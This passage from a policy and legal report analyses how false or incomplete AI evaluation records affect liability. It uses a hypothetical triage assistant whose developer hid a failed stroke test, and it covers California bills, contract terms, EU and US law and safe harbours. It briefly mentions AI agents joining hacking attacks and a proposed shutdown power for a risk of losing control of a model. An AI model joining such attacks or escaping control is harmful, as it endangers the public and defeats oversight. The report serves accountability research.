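- **Computing power.** Developers would have to disclose how much of it they use to automate AI development.

Giving California an outside assessor's unredacted findings would be the biggest improvement. The state mostly receives summaries that the developer wrote, and an assessor who had seen the test logs could tell it what a summary omitted. The state would still depend on the assessor to notice a missing run and on the developer to supply complete logs.

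The wider definition of incidents would also fill a gap. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains that SB 53 sets a high bar for reporting, so critics want it to cover events like the recent hackings. The drawback of the 48-hour deadline is that early reports will often be wrong or incomplete. For example, METR's count of the agents that joined the July attack was not public until late August. The state should therefore accept reports marked as preliminary and punish developers only if they fail to correct them.

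The report also proposes letting officials order the immediate shutdown of a model if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger. The developer could challenge the order in court, and the Office of Emergency Services would investigate afterwards. This power would rarely help when the only problem is missing records. For that, California would need a rule that stops a developer from releasing its next model until it has produced the records of the last one, which is closer to the rule that worked on Volkswagen.

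## What can deployers and injured people do when a record proves wrong?

Suppose a woman tells the triage assistant that she feels dizzy and keeps dropping things. The assistant advises her to rest and rates her case as non-urgent. She is having a stroke, and by the time she reaches an emergency department the next morning she has permanent brain damage. Her lawyers learn that the developer had discarded run 301, in which the model gave a stroke patient the same advice, and had reported 300 clean runs. The triage firm had repeated the developer's figure to the hospital, which bought the assistant partly because of it.

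Fines on the developer would go to the state, so the patient, the hospital and the firm would have to bring their own claims.

| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Patient against hospital | The hospital didn't take reasonable care, and this caused her injury | The hospital may have relied sensibly on the record |
| Patient against firm or developer, in the EU | The product was defective, and the defect caused her injury | The companies hold the technical evidence |
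| Patient against firm or developer, in the US | Usually that the company was careless or its product defective, and that this caused her injury | She may not know which company's part failed |
| Hospital against firm | The firm broke a promise in the contract or made a false statement | The firm may be unable to pay |
| Firm against developer | The developer broke a promise in the contract or made a false statement | The developer's standard terms |
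| Hospital against developer | The developer carelessly gave false information on which the hospital reasonably relied | They have no contract, and the developer may have disclaimed responsibility |

None of these claims succeeds just because the record was false. The hospital would have to show that a true record would have changed its decision, for instance by leading it to send dizzy patients straight to a nurse. The patient would have to show that faster treatment would probably have prevented the damage. If faster treatment would have given her only a 40% chance of avoiding the damage, she would lose under the traditional rule, although some US states compensate people for a lost chance.

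### What the contracts promise

A warranty is a contractual promise that something is true or will work as described. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from certain claims. The hospital may be able to negotiate both with the triage firm, but the firm probably has to start from the developer's standard terms.

OpenAI's *Business Terms*, for example, warrant that its services will conform "in all material respects" to the documentation it provides or publishes. The firm could argue that a system card is published documentation. OpenAI could reply that "documentation" means technical instructions, since the warranty doesn't mention safety evaluations. The terms also don't promise accurate outputs, and they make customers "solely responsible" for evaluating them. Even if the system card did count, a model that fails one emergency in 301 might still match it in all material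 respects.

The indemnities favour OpenAI. OpenAI covers customers against claims that its services infringe intellectual property, while customers cover OpenAI against other people's claims related to the applications they build. If the patient sued OpenAI, the company could therefore ask the triage firm to pay her damages and OpenAI's legal fees, even if the fault lay in the model. The firm could resist, because courts often read such clauses narrowly when a company wants someone else to pay for its own negligence.

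The terms limit each side's total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, but the limit doesn't apply to indemnities. Suppose the firm pays $200,000 a year and settles with the patient for $4 million. If OpenAI broke its warranty through ordinary carelessness, the firm could recover at most $200,000 from it, or 5% of the settlement. If the patient won the $4 million from OpenAI instead, the firm could owe OpenAI the full amount under its indemnity.

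The limit also doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, which could include deliberately hiding run 301. But the firm would have to prove this in binding arbitration, where the parties usually get less access to each other's documents than in court. The copy of the terms is undated, but in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, an automated summary of an August 2026 version lists the same limit and arbitration clause.

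OpenAI's *Service Terms* provide preview and beta services "as-is" and without any indemnity, which is a good reason for the firm not to build a triage assistant on a preview model. In its *Services Agreement*, OpenAI promises to email customers if an update materially reduces functionality. That wouldn't necessarily cover a withdrawn safety result, because the model might work exactly as it did before.

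The firm should ask OpenAI for better contract terms. OpenAI already requires customers to sign a healthcare addendum before they process protected patient data, so the two companies need a separate agreement. In it, the firm could ask for a warranty that certain test results are accurate and include every formal run, a duty to report withdrawn results, and a higher liability limit for false records. The hospital should ask the firm for the same terms, along with proof of insurance, because an indemnity is worth little if the firm goes bankrupt.

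### Suing over a false statement without a contract

The hospital has no contract with the developer, but it might claim negligent misrepresentation. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, it would have to prove that:

- the developer supplied false information in the course of its business;
- the developer was careless in obtaining or communicating it;
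- the developer meant it to guide the hospital, or a limited group that included the hospital, in this kind of decision;
- the hospital justifiably relied on it;
- the hospital lost money as a result.

The limited-group requirement is a serious obstacle because anyone can read a system card. The hospital would have a better claim if the developer had given the emergency results to the triage firm knowing that the firm would show them to hospitals. When the law requires someone to supply information, the Restatement extends liability more broadly, to everyone the duty was meant to protect. A documentation law that named deployers as intended readers could therefore help hospitals both obtain a record and sue if it is false.

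A disclaimer can defeat the claim, as it did in the English case *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963). An advertising agency asked its bank to check a client's finances, and that bank asked the client's own bank, which replied favourably but "without responsibility". The client failed and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords accepted that a careless statement could create liability without a contract, even when it reached the reader through an intermediary, but it rejected the agency's claim because of the disclaimer. An AI developer could add a similar disclaimer to every system card, but it would be much less likely to protect a developer that knew its figures were misleading, since the hospital could then claim fraud.

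The developer might also argue that it told the truth, because the 300 remaining runs did succeed. *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997) is a useful precedent against this argument. Several school officials had written glowing references for an administrator without mentioning accusations of sexual misconduct against him. Another district hired him, and a student there said he had assaulted her. The California Supreme Court let her sue the officials because they had told half the truth and the danger to students was foreseeable, even though she had never read the references. By analogy, the stroke patient wouldn't need to have read the system card, though it's uncertain whether courts would treat a system card like a job reference.

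### The patient's claim in the EU

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), should make the patient's task much easier. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* gives the date as 9 December, as the directive did before a correction in May. Patients will sue under the national laws that implement the directive. Older rules cover an assistant that was already in use in November, and courts may have to decide whether a later change of model brings it under the new rules.

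The directive treats software as a product, and a component doesn't have to be a physical object. The triage firm would be the assistant's manufacturer, and the developer would probably be a component manufacturer. A hospital that builds a tool for its own use is a manufacturer too. If the hospital only bought the assistant, the patient would have to sue the hospital under national negligence law. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that a separate AI Liability Directive would have given claimants access to documentation about high-risk systems to establish the duty of care, but the EU dropped that proposal in 2025.

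The patient doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. She has to prove her injury, a defect and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. One missed stroke may not be enough, since human nurses miss strokes too, so she will want the developer's test records. She can get them in three steps:

1. She gives the court enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, such as the conversation and her medical notes.
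2. The court orders the firm or the developer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. It can protect trade secrets, and it can require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form instead of sending a million raw transcripts.
3. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The company can still try to prove otherwise.

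This gives a company a strong reason to disclose a bad record. But the duty covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". A developer that never saved run 301, or deleted it years before the lawsuit, may have nothing to disclose.

The patient could then try two other presumptions. The court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and she shows that they are likely. It must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm. The directive's recitals give missing logging equipment as an example of such a breach, so the AI Act's logging duty could help patients once it applies.

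The firm may also delete its log of the conversation long before the patient sues. She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable, with a general limit of ten years.

Two of the companies' defences depend on evaluation records. A company isn't liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Run 301 would undermine this defence because the developer's own test had revealed the fault. The maker of a component isn't liable if the defect came from the design of the final product or the instructions of the company that made it. The developer might blame the triage firm's instruction to "keep replies short". The firm could test that claim by rerunning the emergency cases without the instruction.

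If both companies are liable, the patient can recover the full amount from either. Neither company can reduce that amount by blaming a nurse, and no contract term can take away the patient's rights under the directive. A notice that the assistant doesn't give medical advice might affect what safety she could expect, but it wouldn't waive her claim. The company that pays can then seek a contribution from the other under national law, and their contract matters at that stage.

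The EU directive covers people's losses, not businesses', so the hospital can't use it to recover its own. But an insurer that has paid the patient and taken over her rights could bring her claim.

### The patient's claim in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims over the chatbot app Character.AI go ahead. If a court doesn't treat the triage assistant as a product, the patient will probably have to prove negligence, meaning that a company owed her a duty of reasonable care, failed to meet it and caused her injury.

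Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards can help define reasonable care. They rely on a 1932 case in which a court found that a tugboat's owner had breached its duty of care because the boat had no working radio, even though most tugs had none. A radio was cheap compared with the lost cargo. An AI company therefore can't escape liability simply by showing that its competitors' records are just as poor.

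Learned Hand, the judge who wrote the tugboat opinion, later put the comparison into a formula. A precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Suppose the assistant advises 3,000 stroke patients a year and misleads one in 300, or ten patients. If each missed stroke causes $500,000 of harm, and reporting run 301 would have had a 20% chance of leading the firm to fix the fault, the expected benefit is:

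0.2 × 10 × $500,000 = $1 million a year

If reviewing and reporting discarded runs cost $20,000 in staff time, the developer would find it hard to defend skipping it. Courts don't apply the formula mechanically, but the patient's lawyers could make the same comparison in words.

Kierans and colleagues go further and suggest that many AI companies are already breaching a duty of care. In its voluntary guidance for generative AI, NIST suggests having a plan to halt development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk, and the researchers see little public evidence that companies have one. Their suggestion of a breach probably overstates the case. NIST lets companies adapt its framework to their needs, and a court may treat the framework as evidence without treating every departure from it as negligence. The patient would also have to show that the missing plan caused her injury.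 Her case would be stronger if the developer had publicly promised to record all its tests and then didn't.

She may not know whether to blame the model, the firm's instructions or the hospital. Kierans and colleagues report that injured patients already face this problem with other medical AI. Pre-trial discovery would help her obtain the records. But if a company has lost electronic evidence that it should have preserved, a federal court can tell the jury to presume the evidence was unfavourable to the company only if the company meant to deprive her of it. According to PRIA's *Artificial intelligence*, California's AB 316 stops companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI acted alone.

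### Trading records for protection from lawsuits

A safe harbour gives a company some protection from lawsuits if it meets certain conditions. California considered a strong version of this for audited AI models and adopted a very weak one.

An early version of SB 813 would have given a company a complete defence against injury claims, except those involving intentional misconduct, if a state-approved private body had certified the model. A later version would have created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. The law that passed, as reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), makes the fact that a company had a qualifying audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

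According to Mondaq, the meaning of that phrase is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The patient could also use an audit against the developer if the audit had flagged missed strokes and the developer ignored the finding.

The main argument for safe harbours is that they reward careful companies. A developer that could predict its legal costs might publish more and spend less on defensive legal work. Kierans and colleagues want a federal certification programme that would cap liability for AI developers with good documentation. They point to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps American nuclear companies' liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry.

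The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), an analysis of the early bill, gives the case against immunity, which is that companies have less reason to be careful and injured people must bear losses they didn't cause. It also notes that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers. A liability cap backed by insurance is less harsh than immunity because patients still receive some compensation, although people injured in a very large disaster might not receive enough.

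#### The RISE bill

Senator Cynthia Lummis's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, a U.S. bill, would give developers immunity when a licensed professional uses their product to serve a client and the product makes an error. In return, developers would have to publish a model card and the main instructions that shape the model's behaviour, and give professionals clear documentation of known limitations and failures. They could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to give a written reason for each redaction.

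The developer would also have to update the documents within 30 days of deploying a new version or discovering a material new failure. If missing this deadline caused harm, the immunity wouldn't apply. It also wouldn't cover recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

Hospitals would benefit from parts of the bill, because it would require more useful disclosure than the state frontier laws do. According to the Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), professionals would still have a duty to verify outputs and stand behind their advice. But a nurse can't verify that a developer reported all its test runs.

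The bill's definition of a developer includes companies that sell an AI product under their own name. The model's developer and the triage firm might therefore both be immune, leaving the patient to sue the nurse or the hospital. The immunity might not apply if the assistant sent its advice to the patient before any professional saw it.

The bill could also reward a developer for not looking closely at its tests. If an engineer discarded run 301 without reading it, the developer could say it never discovered the failure. The bill would also require a developer's model cards to be only as rigorous as those of its peers, whereas under the tugboat case, following common practice is not enough on its own.

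AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no co-sponsors for the bill and no action since its introduction. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. A better law would give the developer a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care and withdraw it if the run list was incomplete, even if no one intended to deceive.

### Would staff write less down?

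If a court can order a developer to disclose its records, the developer's lawyers may tell staff to write fewer of them. There is good evidence of this in cybersecurity. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often discourage investigators from writing full reports or recommendations after a breach, because opponents might obtain them in a lawsuit. The victims then find it harder to learn what went wrong.

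Aviation provides some evidence that protection encourages people to report. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that shielded aviation staff from punishment for incidents they reported. Reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900. However, the law also made it an offence not to report, so protection can't explain the whole increase. The threat of punishment may also deter people from reporting more than the threat of a lawsuit against their employer does.

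Experience at the University of Michigan's hospitals suggests that disclosing errors doesn't have to lead to more lawsuits. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month per 100,000 patient encounters after the hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospitals were at fault. Malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may explain only part of the drop. An AI developer facing thousands of claims over the same fault might also have more to lose from disclosing it than a hospital dealing with one patient at a time.

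Protected reporting is a sensible response to this worry. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others in aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for accidental violations that people report within ten days, but not for crimes. American hospitals can send analyses of errors to patient safety organisations without having to disclose those analyses to people who sue. This protection doesn't cover the patient's original medical record.

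AI law could make the same distinction. It could keep an engineer's memo about why the model missed a stroke confidential but leave the transcript and the list of runs available to courts. Otherwise, the developer could hide a bad result by putting it in a protected memo. An automatically generated list would preserve the basic evidence even if staff were afraid to write it down.

### When the hospital should have known better

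A false record doesn't excuse every hospital that relied on it. If the reliance was unreasonable, the hospital could lose its claim against the developer, or part of it, and become liable to the patient for its own negligence. Its reliance would be hard to defend in several situations:

- **The record was out of date.** The tests covered the July version, and the firm had told the hospital about the move to the August version. The hospital neither asked for new results nor repeated its own trial.
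- **The hospital had changed the configuration.** The firm's results depended on a nurse reviewing every patient whom the assistant rated as non-urgent, and the hospital stopped those reviews to save time.
- **The hospital ignored a warning.** Nurses had reported three dizzy patients who received bad advice, but nobody paused the assistant or told the firm.

A hospital that skipped its own trial would also be in a weak position, even if other hospitals did the same, because the tugboat rule applies to hospitals too. But it would be unreasonable to expect the hospital to find a run that the developer had secretly deleted. Like TÜV Rheinland in the breast implant case, the hospital shouldn't have to assume fraud, but it should investigate once it has evidence of a problem.

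The hospital should therefore keep a dated copy of everything it relied on, including the developer's report, the firm's answers, its own trial results and any later notices. It should also write down why it considered the evidence sufficient. If the developer later edits its system card, the hospital can still prove what the card contained on the day it bought the assistant.
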